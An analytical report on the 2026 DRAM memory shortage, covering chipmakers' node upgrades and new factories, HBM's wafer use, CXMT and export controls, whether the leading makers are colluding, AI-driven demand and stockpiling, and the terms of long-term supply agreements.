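TrendForce reports that the major suppliers are expanding through node upgrades. Samsung's 1c node gives about 70% more bits per wafer than 1a at equal yields, but the gain comes late. Suppose a maker has 100 lines with equal output and converts 20 of them from 1a to 1c. The lines stand idle for three months while engineers change the machines, then run for nine months at 80% of the old node's yield. While running, each produces 1.7 × 0.8 = 1.36 times as much as before, so over the year the 20 lines produce as much as

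20 × 0.75 × 1.36 ≈ 20.4

old lines would have. The maker's total output rises from 100 to 100.4. In the second year, with yields back to normal, the same 20 lines do the work of 34, and total output reaches 114. The idle time and the yield are assumptions, but any plausible figures delay most of the benefit by a year or so.

SK hynix plans to raise the share of its 1c node quickly, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Micron expects its current 1-gamma node to become the highest-volume node in its history and plans volume production on the next node in the second half of 2027. But its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts in June that each new node adds fewer bits than the last, according to the transcript *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Makers benefit from saying so during a shortage, but the long slowdown in DRAM density,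 which is visible in the chips themselves, supports the claim.

### More machines in existing buildings

SK hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Micron bought a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, with about 300,000 square feet of clean room. In June 2026, it expected meaningful shipments from the factory by mid-2027, a quarter earlier than it had previously forecast. Micron has also started making DDR4 on its 1-alpha node in Virginia for customers such as car and medical-equipment makers.

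Mehrotra says that suppliers of NAND storage chips are also converting clean-room space to DRAM, which eases the DRAM shortage but reduces NAND output. Once the leading makers have filled the extra space, they can add wafers only by constructing new buildings.

### New factories

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, estimates in *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* that a new plant takes at least two years to build and equip. Mehrotra blames long construction times, too few skilled tradespeople, slow permits and the need for more electricity.

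Samsung is building its fifth factory, P5, at Pyeongtaek. *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026) reports that in July the frame of the first building was going up and Samsung had nearly finished choosing tools for its first line. Samsung has since talked with suppliers about moving delivery of the main tools from July or August 2027 to May or June, according to *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026). Work on P5's second building began in June 2026, half a year early, according to *三星提前半年启动平泽P5 Fab 2晶圆厂建设* (2026), a machine-written DoNews item. It gives a planned output of 200,000–300,000 wafers a month from 2029 and a cost of about 60 trillion won.

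Samsung also now aims to open its first factory at Yongin in 2029, one to two years ahead of plan, according to industry sources cited in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). A Samsung line for assembling HBM stacks should start a year early, according to *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (Lee, 2026).

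| Date | Maker | Project | Milestone | Change of plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | CXMT | Line and technology upgrades | Application to raise 29.5 billion yuan from a listing | – |
| End of 2026 | SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity | – |
| First quarter 2027 | SK hynix | First Yongin factory | Main tools begin to arrive | – |
| First half 2027 | Micron | HBM packaging, Singapore | Meaningful output | – |
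| May–June 2027 | Samsung | P5, first building | Main tools begin to arrive | Two months earlier, under discussion |
| Mid-2027 | Micron | Tongluo, existing clean room | Meaningful shipments | One quarter earlier |
| Mid-2027 | Micron | First Idaho factory | First wafers | On schedule |
| June 2028 | Samsung | HBM packaging, Asan | Start of operation | One year earlier |
| Late 2028 | Micron | Second Idaho factory | First wafers | – |
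| 2029 | Samsung | P5, second building | Start of production | Work began half a year early |
| 2029 | Samsung | First Yongin factory | Start of operation | One to two years earlier |

The milestones mark different stages. After the tools arrive, engineers have to install and tune them, and after the first wafers come out, customers have to test the chips while yields improve. Micron expects its first Idaho wafers in mid-2027 and only a gradual improvement in the industry's supply in 2028. The two packaging plants will let makers turn more chips into finished HBM but will not add DRAM wafers.

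The schedule supports the makers' claim that they can do little to raise output before mid-2027. It gives less support to forecasts that the shortage will last until 2030, because at least four large new factories should be producing by 2029.

### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, said in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto 2026, *Micron*). Micron gave a similar warning at the Hot Chips engineering conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

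Part of the difference is the size of HBM chips, which are about twice as large as DDR chips of the same capacity. The rest comes mainly from stacking, because one bad chip or bond can ruin a whole stack. If each layer succeeds 97% of the time, a stack of twelve works with a probability of

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

so the maker needs 2 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 2.9 times as much wafer area for each good bit. With eight layers the ratio would be 2.6, and with sixteen it would be 3.3. Makers keep their real yields secret, so the 97% is only for illustration, but it shows why taller stacks use more silicon per bit.

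Some large customers have reportedly asked for HBM stacks of eight chips instead of twelve. SK hynix says they want to spread a limited supply over more AI processors (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Shorter stacks should also waste fewer chips.

A rough estimate of HBM's present use of wafers starts from its tenth of DRAM revenue. If HBM still sold for about the same price per bit as conventional DRAM, as TechInsights found in the second quarter, it was also about a tenth of the bits, and at a ratio of three to one its share of wafers was

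(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%

The next table shows what would happen if makers moved another 10% of all their wafers into HBM, or 10% out of it. One unit is the number of bits on a conventional wafer.

| Wafers used for HBM, out of 100 | Conventional bits | HBM bits | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 85 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| 25 (estimate for the third quarter of 2026) | 75 | 8.3 | 83.3 |
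| 35 | 65 | 11.7 | 76.7 |

Moving 10% of wafers into HBM would raise HBM output by 40% but cut conventional DRAM supply by 13% and total bits by 8%. Moving the same number of wafers from HBM to conventional DRAM would increase conventional supply by 13% without any construction.

Better yields would also free up wafers. *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported that the three leaders were competing in July to raise the yield of HBM4. If they got 25% more good HBM from each wafer, they could make the same amount with 20 wafers instead of 25. Using the other five for conventional DRAM would increase its supply by nearly 7%.

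### Are wafers moving back to DDR5?

At equal prices per bit, a wafer of HBM brings in a third as much revenue as a wafer of conventional DRAM, and the maker still has to pay for stacking. HBM would need to sell for about $5.70 per gigabit to match a wafer sold at the third-quarter average of $1.90. TrendForce forecasts at most $5.50 for HBM4 in 2027, and Hwang expects about $4. To match a wafer of DDR5 sold at September's contract price of $3, HBM would need to sell for $9.

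Micron's accounts show a smaller gap. The unit that sells its HBM had a gross margin of 83% from March to May, while the units for other data-centre customers and for phones and PCs each had 87%. But the HBM unit also sells ordinary memory to cloud companies, so these margins understate the difference between the two products. Margins also measure profit relative to sales, and a maker short of clean-room space cares more about profit per wafer.

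By summer, makers showed signs of responding. In late June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK hynix was converting lines to HBM4 more slowly and giving more capacity to conventional DRAM. Three weeks later, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both Korean makers were putting spare or flexible capacity into server DDR5 while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised.

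Those promises probably explain why the shift wasn't larger. Micron had allocated all its 2026 HBM by the end of 2025, before conventional DRAM prices rose most steeply. A maker that broke its promises would also risk being left out of the next generation of AI processors, because their designers choose memory suppliers well in advance.

The incentive to make DDR5 instead of HBM seems to have weakened since. In September, Samsung was reportedly considering outsourcing DDR5 production to make more HBM (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM*). At the end of that month, Micron said it had agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which narrowed the margin gap with conventional DRAM (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). TechInsights expects HBM's premium per bit to widen for the rest of the decade. If so, HBM will take a growing share of the new factories'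 wafers.

Micron deliberately keeps its share of HBM close to its share of all DRAM. Mehrotra says this leaves enough wafers for customers who need other memory, such as PC and car makers.

The new factories will add fewer bits of memory if a larger share of wafers goes to HBM. If the 50% growth in capacity that Hwang expects between 2026 and 2028 means wafers, and HBM's share of them rises from 25% to 35%, then every 100 wafers made now would become 97.5 of conventional DRAM and 52.5 of HBM. Assuming an HBM wafer holds a third as many bits as a conventional one, total supply would rise by 38%, from the equivalent of 83.3 conventional wafers to 115, and conventional supply would rise by 30%. If density also improved by 7% a year, total bits would grow by about 26% a year. That would be faster than the roughly 10% growth of the past year, but it would end the shortage only if demand grew more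 slowly than supply.

### CXMT, the main outside source

CXMT's revenue rose 7.1-fold over the year to the third quarter, while industry revenue from conventional DRAM rose about 5.5-fold. If the industry shipped 10% more bits of conventional DRAM, prices rose about fivefold, and CXMT must have shipped around 43% more bits to reach its revenue. If the industry shipped 24% more bits, CXMT must have shipped about 61% more.

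At the industry's average price, CXMT's $17 billion of revenue corresponds to about 9 billion gigabits. CXMT would have accounted for between a sixth and just over a quarter of the world's growth in bits supplied over the year, even though it has only 9% of revenue. This estimate assumes CXMT's prices rose in line with the market. If they started unusually low and then caught up, its volumes grew less than estimated.

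CXMT's memory has become good enough for demanding customers. In November 2025 the company showed DDR5 chips running at 8,000 megabits per second per connection. Its growing server sales are further evidence, since server operators usually test memory at length before buying it to avoid errors that can bring down many users' work at once. CXMT's production costs also look competitive. At a gross margin of 89.5% and the average price of $1.90 per gigabit, it would spend about 20 cents per gigabit, about the same as Micron, although Micron's costs include expensive HBM.

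Neil Shah of Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to grow sharply if it can expand enough to supply PC makers and large international customers. In TweakTown's *Samsung leads the DRAM market in 2026 as China's CXMT gains ground*, he says the question is when, not how, CXMT will join the three leaders. But CXMT won't necessarily make the memory that is scarcest for consumers. Counterpoint Research noted in January that CXMT, like Samsung and SK hynix, was moving production from older types of memory to profitable server DDR5.

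A lack of money no longer limits CXMT much. When it applied to list in Shanghai in December 2025, it sought 29.5 billion yuan for upgrades and research. Its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 106 billion yuan, more than three times that amount.

Equipment is harder for Chinese chipmakers to get. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export American chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make DRAM with features (half-pitch) of 18 nanometres or less. In December 2024 it tightened its definition of advanced DRAM and restricted sales of HBM to China. The Dutch government doesn't let ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, sell them to Chinese chipmakers. Micron has signed a multiyear supply agreement with ASML to secure these machines for its later nodes. EUV machines print the finest patterns in a single step, while China's CXMT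 has to repeat steps on older machines, which takes longer and makes high yields harder to achieve.

The December 2024 rules left CXMT itself off the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, so it could still buy some less advanced American tools. In January 2025 the US Defense Department put CXMT on a list of companies it links to China's military. The listing gives American customers a reason to hesitate before buying CXMT's chips, though it does not ban private companies from doing so.

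US controls also affect the Korean makers. SK hynix makes part of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, and needs US approval to bring American tools there.

CXMT can therefore ease the shortage of conventional DRAM before it can compete in HBM. More CXMT memory in Chinese computers and servers would free Korean and American memory for other buyers, including those that never use Chinese chips. Tighter export controls would weaken this effect, and neither CXMT's profits nor high prices can remove that risk.

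### The suspicion of deliberate restraint

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have 88% of DRAM revenue, and all three once took part in a price-fixing cartel. The US Department of Justice found that between 1999 and 2002 DRAM makers had agreed on the prices they charged large computer companies, including Dell, Apple and Hewlett-Packard. Samsung pleaded guilty and paid $300 million, Hynix (now SK hynix) $185 million, Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Several managers went to prison. Micron cooperated with the investigation and avoided a fine under the department's leniency programme. The makers later paid $310 million to settle claims by US states and people who had bought products containing DRAM. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million for the same cartel and gave Micron immunity.

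The leading makers also have the money to build more. SK hynix had 114.5 trillion won in cash at the end of September 2026, almost three times the minimum it planned to invest that year. Micron intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. The reported cost of P5's second building is little more than half of Samsung's operating profit in one quarter.

The makers' public statements often suggest restraint. Mehrotra promised that Micron would stay "disciplined" and adjust its supply plans to the market. Samsung says it will build clean rooms early but bring in tools as demand requires. IDC sees deliberate restraint among the big makers, and CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes the three companies' posture as apparently uniform. Acer's chairman has accused them of price signalling.

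Even HBM production fits this suspicion. The leading makers kept wafers in HBM although it earned less per wafer than conventional DRAM, which held down the supply of conventional DRAM and raised its price. One thing US courts look for in price-fixing cases is a company giving up profit in a way that pays only if its rivals do the same.

A similar accusation has already failed in court. In April 2018, during the previous boom, American consumers sued the three companies in California, alleging that they had agreed to restrict supply from 2016. The consumers cited parallel cuts in output growth and public remarks about discipline. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in March 2022, finding the alleged behaviour at least as consistent with each company pursuing its own interest as with an agreement. The case ended before the companies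 had to hand over internal documents on the merits, so the court found the public evidence too weak but did not rule out an agreement.

### Caution without an agreement

US antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, but it lets a company watch its rivals, consider past losses and decide alone to build slowly. DRAM makers have good reason to build slowly, since a factory ordered at the peak of a boom may open in a slump. Shareholders also push them to limit spending. When Micron raised its investment plan in March 2026, the spending overshadowed an otherwise upbeat forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

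A large maker also gains little from extra output, because the added supply lowers the price of everything else it sells. Gartner links a 6.3% shortage to a 125% rise in price, which implies that a 1% change in world supply would move the price by about 12%. The table shows what would happen if one maker raised its output by 1%, using shares of revenue in place of shares of bits.

| | Increase in world supply | Fall in price |
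| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung | 0.38% | 4.6% |
| SK hynix | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Micron | 0.21% | 2.5% |
| CXMT | 0.09% | 1.1% |

Samsung would sell 1% more memory at a price 4.6% lower, so its revenue would fall. It could see this without any agreement with SK hynix. CXMT would roughly break even. The real drop in price would probably be smaller, because price ceilings protect many buyers and others find ways to use less memory over time. If prices moved only a quarter as much, Samsung would about break even and the other three would gain.

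The same arithmetic weakens the case for a cartel. If prices respond this strongly, the three leaders together could earn more by cutting output, yet the industry shipped 4% more bits in the third quarter than in the second. Samsung also gained five points of market share during the year, while Micron lost about as many. Members of a cartel usually try to keep their shares stable, because a company that loses customers has a reason to cheat.

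Investment is also rising quickly. Micron planned to spend about $27 billion in the financial year that ended in early September 2026. It expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the following financial year and more in the second, so the total should nearly double. In March, Micron had mentioned an increase of just over $10 billion. SK hynix says its investment will rise significantly in 2027.

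The increase in Micron's investment looks smaller when compared with its sales. Investment was about 20% of revenue in the 2026 financial year and will be about the same in the following quarter if the company spends the $25 billion evenly. Micron is building much more than before, but it is investing a smaller share of its revenue than chipmakers did in the 1990s, when the industry's share passed 30%.

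The changes to factory schedules are better evidence against collusion than the spending totals are. Samsung moved several projects forward by between two months and two years, and Micron moved its Tongluo schedule forward by three months. Companies that had agreed to keep memory scarce would have little reason to hurry. Still, much of the new money is going into buildings, including more than half of Micron's planned spending increase for the 2027 financial year, and the makers can still decide how fast to equip them.

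### What the concentration index shows

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000, and 20 companies of equal size would score 500. Counterpoint's shares for the four largest DRAM makers give

third quarter 2025: 33² + 33² + 26² + 5² ≈ 2,880

third quarter 2026: 38² + 29² + 21² + 9² ≈ 2,810

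The smaller makers would add only a few points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and DRAM is far above that in both years. The index fell because Samsung's gain in market share raised it slightly less than SK hynix's and Micron's losses lowered it.

A fall of 70 points is too small to mean much, because rounding shares to whole percentages could alone produce an error that large. TrendForce's shares for the three leaders, with 9% for CXMT, give about 2,760 for the third quarter of 2026.

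The index shows that coordination would be feasible, since three companies can watch one another more easily than 20 can. But concentration barely changed during the year in which the price rose about fourfold, so it can't explain the rise. The change in demand is a much more likely cause. High concentration may explain why makers were cautious about increasing supply once prices had risen.

### How to tell collusion from caution

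Private messages between memory makers about prices, or a confession from a company seeking leniency, would settle whether they are colluding, which public forecasts and similar spending plans cannot do. In the cartel of 1999–2002, managers at rival companies told each other the prices they were quoting to particular customers.

Without such evidence, how makers treat customers who offer to pay for expansion would help show whether they are cautious or colluding. A cautious maker won't build for demand that may vanish, but it has less reason to refuse a customer who commits to buy fixed volumes for years and puts down a deposit. Micron had secured $32 billion in financial commitments from such customers by the end of September 2026, most of it in cash deposits, and it is expanding, which fits caution better than collusion. Caution would be a poor explanation if all three leading makers refused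 profitable offers like these while they had empty clean rooms and could get the tools.

Factories running below capacity during a shortage would also be suspicious, unless the maker was changing nodes or lacked parts. An abrupt halt to tool orders at all three companies would be suspicious if prices and customer orders were still rising, but reasonable if demand had already weakened.

Outsiders can follow some of this as it happens, because Korean equipment suppliers disclose large contracts. In early December 2026 one of them, STI, announced a 96.5 billion won contract with Samsung, which 박 says is probably for the system that pipes chemicals to the machines at P5. The contract runs until 5 April 2027, and orders for the main production tools should follow around then if Samsung keeps to its faster schedule.

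## Whether AI demand is firm enough to hold prices

DRAM makers can add little output before mid-2027, so until then DRAM prices depend mainly on whether AI companies keep buying at the current rate. Their demand would be weaker than it looks if much of the memory is sitting in storage, or if they rely on financing they could lose.

### Why AI needs conventional DRAM as well as HBM

An AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the processor must read the weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. HBM that transfers 8 terabytes a second can deliver them all in about 9 milliseconds. The DDR5 in a large server would take about 117 milliseconds at roughly 0.6 terabytes a second. Operators therefore keep the weights in HBM when a model has to answer quickly.

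The model also saves intermediate results for the text it has already read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Meta has published the design of its Llama 3.1 70B model, so its cache is easy to calculate. For every token, each of its 80 layers saves eight keys and eight values, with 128 two-byte numbers in each:

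2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs 33 gigabytes, nearly half as much as the weights. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

When a user pauses, the operator can move the cache out of HBM into the cheaper conventional DRAM beside the CPU, and copy it back when the user returns. Copying the cache back is usually faster than recomputing it. A CPU with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM could hold about 45 caches of this size.

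Agents add a second use for memory. When an agent fixes a bug in a program, for example, the model on the GPU chooses a command, such as one that runs the program's tests. A CPU runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own memory, and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose the next command, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times. While the tests run, the GPU can serve other users, but the sandbox and the agent's cache still occupy memory. If each sandbox takes 8 gigabytes, a thousand agents need 8 terabytes of conventional DRAM for their sandboxes alone.

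### Fewer GPUs for each CPU

Counterpoint found that AI data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, according to Le Monde Informatique, and two other firms support this finding. TechInsights describes a shift from roughly four towards one. TrendForce (2026) starts from eight and sees the ratio moving to four or fewer, with two in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. All three firms link the change to agents. Their starting points differ by a factor of two, probably because they count different machines, so their figures support the direction of the change better than any exact ratio.

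The ratio alone also gives little information about memory. The table compares three generations of Nvidia systems, using the maximum amount of conventional DRAM that each normally carries.

| | GPUs per CPU | DRAM per CPU | DRAM per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DGX H100 server | 4 | 1 TB | 0.25 TB |
| Grace Blackwell rack | 2 | 0.48 TB | 0.24 TB |
| Vera Rubin rack | 2 | 1.5 TB | 0.75 TB |

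The move from four GPUs per CPU to two added no memory per GPU in these systems, because each Grace CPU had less than half as much DRAM as the CPUs it replaced. Nvidia chose the two-to-one ratio when it designed the rack, before agents were widely used. The tripling came with Vera Rubin, which has more memory on each CPU. A one-to-one ratio would require many more CPU-only servers, and those would be better evidence of demand from agents.

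A Vera Rubin rack with 36 CPUs holds 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM, or 432,000 gigabits. If Nvidia's customers installed 10,000 racks in a quarter, they would need 4.3 billion gigabits, about 4% of the world's supply and as much as the industry's increase in shipments in the third quarter of 2026. AI's demand for conventional DRAM is therefore significant, and is part of the reason HBM's share of revenue has fallen.

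### Memory that waits in storage

Buyers have also been building up stocks. In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of CPUs slowed server assembly, and DRAM piled up at US cloud companies, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). The companies kept buying because they expected a worse shortage in 2027. TrendForce estimated that RDIMM supply would grow by only 15–20% that year, much less than server CPU shipments. Later in July, TrendForce reported in *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) that this "defensive stockpiling" was expanding.

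Stockpiling differs from double ordering, in which a customer places several orders and means to cancel all but one. Hwang sees a risk of double ordering in servers and says phone makers went through such a scramble in 2026.

A modest stockpile is enough to affect the whole market. Suppose servers take half of the world's DRAM, or about 4 billion gigabits a week, and their buyers stockpile an extra four weeks' supply over a year. That takes 16 billion gigabits, or 4% of a year's output. Gartner linked the year's price rise to a shortage of 6.3%, so stockpiling on this scale would account for most of that shortage. If buyers then used up the extra stock in six months, demand would be nearly 8% lower during that time, even if every server kept running.

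The memory stocks at US cloud companies are less worrying than ordinary hoarding because the companies plan to install the modules in servers once the CPU shortage eases. TrendForce expects CPU supply to improve through 2027. But cloud companies that install stored memory need to buy less that quarter, so purchases could weaken just as AI data centres expand fastest.

*삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies cut their memory orders in the fourth quarter and that North American companies took up the DRAM. The Chinese companies ordered fewer solid-state drives because they couldn't get enough GPUs and had too much stock. Those reasons could also apply to DRAM, since a company that can't get GPUs has little use for the memory that goes with them.

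### Smaller modules and leaner software

Buyers are also putting less memory in some machines. Since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have replaced some of the 96 GB and 128 GB modules in their servers with 32 GB and 64 GB ones, partly to save money and partly because CPUs are in short supply. Switching a 16-module server from 96 GB to 64 GB modules cuts its memory by a third, from 1.5 terabytes to 1 terabyte. The amount of memory in general-purpose servers can therefore fall while the amount in AI racks rises.

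Hwang argues that executives' remarks about trimmed DRAM and HBM specifications are "not a demand signal", even though high prices are also leading customers to reuse DRAM from old data centres. That is a reasonable judgement of how much memory customers want, but it is less convincing about how much they will buy, since a module from an old server replaces a new one. The trimming does give makers some protection in a slump, because many customers would probably go back to larger modules if prices fell, and their purchases would slow the fall.

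Software can reduce the need for memory much faster than hardware changes can. TurboQuant, a method from Google researchers, stores each number in the key-value cache in about 3.5 bits instead of 16, with no loss of quality in their tests. This would shrink the 33-gigabyte cache to about 7 gigabytes, so ten such conversations plus the model's weights would need 142 gigabytes instead of 400. Memory use would return to 400 gigabytes at about 46 conversations.

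Cheaper AI may well attract that much extra use, particularly from agents that run for hours. Makers sold nearly everything they produced in 2026 even though memory-saving software was already public, but demand might have been higher without it. TurboQuant doesn't reduce the memory that sandboxes need, because they run ordinary programs, so demand for conventional DRAM is somewhat less exposed to this kind of saving than demand for HBM.

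### Orders that depend on finance

The capital spending of the largest cloud companies will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, according to a forecast in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). Memory accounts for 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With spending in 2025 set at 100, the forecast implies:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All capital spending | 198 | 297 |
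| DRAM and NAND | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by about 9%. Cloud companies would probably struggle to use so much more memory with less money for the processors it serves. They would have to spend more than TrendForce forecast, or memory would have to take a smaller share. TrendForce made that forecast in August, and its cut to its 2027 revenue forecast in November was a step towards a smaller share for memory. Vivek Arya of Bank of America put memory at a lower 35% of spending on AI infrastructure in June and warned that high memory prices could act as a "tax" on data-centre growth, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*.

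The largest cloud companies can pay for much of this from their profits. The weaker buyers are "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI processors and often borrow to buy them. Nvidia helps finance some of its customers, and Hwang lists these arrangements among the risks. 第一财经 reports that suppliers have been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter. They worry that Nvidia may change its financing of neoclouds, that US policy may slow the building of data centres, and that export limits may redirect advanced chips. TrendForce says DRAM purchasing has slowed slightly as a result.

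Kim Yong-kwan, who heads management strategy at Samsung's chip division, said in November that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market, so the financial trouble of a few of them is unlikely to threaten AI's growth (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*). If that figure describes memory purchases, it is less reassuring for DRAM prices than for AI as a whole. If neoclouds halved their orders, they would free about 4% of supply, which is most of the shortage in Gartner's figures. To support prices, larger companies would then have to take up those orders, as North American companies did with the Chinese orders.

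### How to tell use from hoarding

Sales figures don't separate use from hoarding, but other signs can.

| Sign | If customers are using the memory | If they are hoarding it | Evidence from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makers' stocks | Low | Low until orders fall | 2–4 weeks at mid-year |
| Customers' stocks | Grow in line with servers | Grow faster than servers | Rose at US cloud companies in the second quarter |
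| Cancellations | Few, and others buy the supply | Spread from one customer to the next | Some in China, with North American buyers taking the supply |
| Spot prices | Stay above contract prices | Fall below contract prices | Above, but slipping in late November |

Makers' inventories are the easiest to measure but the least useful for judging whether demand is firm. *详解存储长协* (研外之意, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs put Samsung's and SK hynix's inventories at two to four weeks at the end of June, compared with four to five in normal times and more than ten before past slumps. Micron (2026) reported inventories of $8.6 billion at the end of May, up from $8.4 billion nine months earlier, even though its sales had soared. These figures rule out a glut at the makers, but they don't rule out hoarding by customers, which would also keep makers' inventories low.

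Spot prices give a mixed signal. On 27 November a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost $60.33 on the spot market, 26% more than September's contract price of $48, though contract prices have probably risen since. An 8 Gb DDR4 chip cost $42.71, 55% more than October's contract price. Both spot prices were down less than 1% from the previous trading day, too little to count as a reversal.

A high spot price is also weaker evidence that buyers are using the memory than it was in earlier cycles. If makers send less memory to the spot market, its price can stay high even while cloud companies' stocks grow, and those companies rarely sell surplus modules there. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that makers were restricting shipments in the fourth quarter even though prices were rising much more slowly, and that industry sources expected supply from the leaders to shrink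 by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects the makers' total shipments to grow, so the cut probably applies to module makers and others who lack long-term agreements. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) had reported that these agreements would worsen the shortage.

The most useful figure would therefore be how many weeks of server memory the large cloud companies hold, compared with the number of CPUs they receive. If CPU deliveries improve in 2027, falling memory stocks would mean the 2026 purchases were for real use, while continued growth would mean they were not. The evidence so far suggests that most of the demand is real, with some stockpiling.

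### What the long-term agreements contain

Memory supply contracts used to last about a year, but most new ones last five. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that the new contracts tie up as much as 70% of makers' capacity. The usual share between 2023 and 2025 was 20–30%. Many are take-or-pay contracts, which require the customer to pay for the agreed volume even if it doesn't want the memory. The customer may also pay part of the price years in advance.

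The table gives the terms reported in the summer of 2026. Several come from bank analysts and not from the makers.

| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual length | Five years, extended each year | Five years | Five years, or three for car-industry customers |
| Share covered | 60–70% of planned capacity once all are signed | 50–60% | About 20% of DRAM shipments |
| Limit on price rises | Reportedly none | Reportedly none in the newest contracts | Market price of the second quarter of 2026 |
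| Limit on price falls | 5% a quarter | Not known | A fixed floor |
| Advance payments | Large, about a quarter of them received | Not known | $22 billion in deposits and guarantees |

Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* that Samsung had signed with five leading data-centre companies by the end of July. SK hynix said in October that its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold until 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation.

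Micron has disclosed the most about its agreements. The first 16 include four with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller customers in the car industry. The price ceiling and floor apply to the largest agreements, while several others have fixed prices or no price limits, according to the call transcript from Earnings Whispers. S&P Global reports that about $18 billion of the $22 billion in commitments was cash that Micron could use freely, and $4 billion was letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. The total had grown to $32 billion by the end of September.

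TrendForce's finding that price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy is hard to reconcile with the reports that Samsung and SK hynix set no ceiling. Micron's agreements covered about a fifth of its DRAM in June, or 4% of the world's. Even if they now cover half of its DRAM, that is about 10% of the world's. Most of the capped volume must therefore come from Samsung and SK hynix, and it would be roughly 60% of what they sell. The bank analysts may have described only the newest contracts, or TrendForce may have counted only certain customers. TrendForce's finding fits the prices better, since SK hynix's agreements clearly held back its prices in the spring.

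### How low are the floors?

Micron's gross margin peaked at a little over 60% in earlier booms, and the company says its floor prices would give it a higher margin than that. At a cost of about 20 cents per gigabit, a 62% margin requires a price of 53 cents, so the floor should be above 53 cents.

The $100 billion that Micron can enforce gives another estimate of the price floor. In the spring of 2026, the company sold $31.3 billion of DRAM and about $10 billion of other products, mostly NAND, in a quarter. The agreements covered a fifth of the DRAM and a third of the NAND, which would bring in about $39 billion a year at spring prices. Spread over five years, $100 billion is $20 billion a year, or about half as much. If the agreed volumes stay constant, the floor is therefore about half the spring price, or around 80 cents per gigabit. It would be lower if volumes rise.

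A floor at this level protects Micron from losses but would do little to keep DRAM prices near their current level. Jeff Pu estimates that the most likely price in 2028 is about $1.00 per gigabit, which is above the floor.

### When half of purchases have a ceiling

In a simple example, half of all purchases are made under agreements that follow the market price between a floor of 80 cents per gigabit and a ceiling of $1.60, about the average price in the second quarter of 2026. The other half are always made at the market price. If the market price were $2.20, the first half would cost $1.60 per gigabit and the overall average would be $1.90, which was the actual average in the third quarter.

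| Market price | Price under the agreements | Average of the two halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.75 | $1.60 | $2.18 |
| $2.20 | $1.60 | $1.90 |
| $1.60 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.50 | $0.80 | $0.65 |

When the market price rises 25%, from $2.20 to $2.75, the average price rises only about 14%, so a slower rise in the average doesn't necessarily mean the shortage is easing. For the average to rise 10–15% in this example, customers without a price ceiling must pay 17–26% more.

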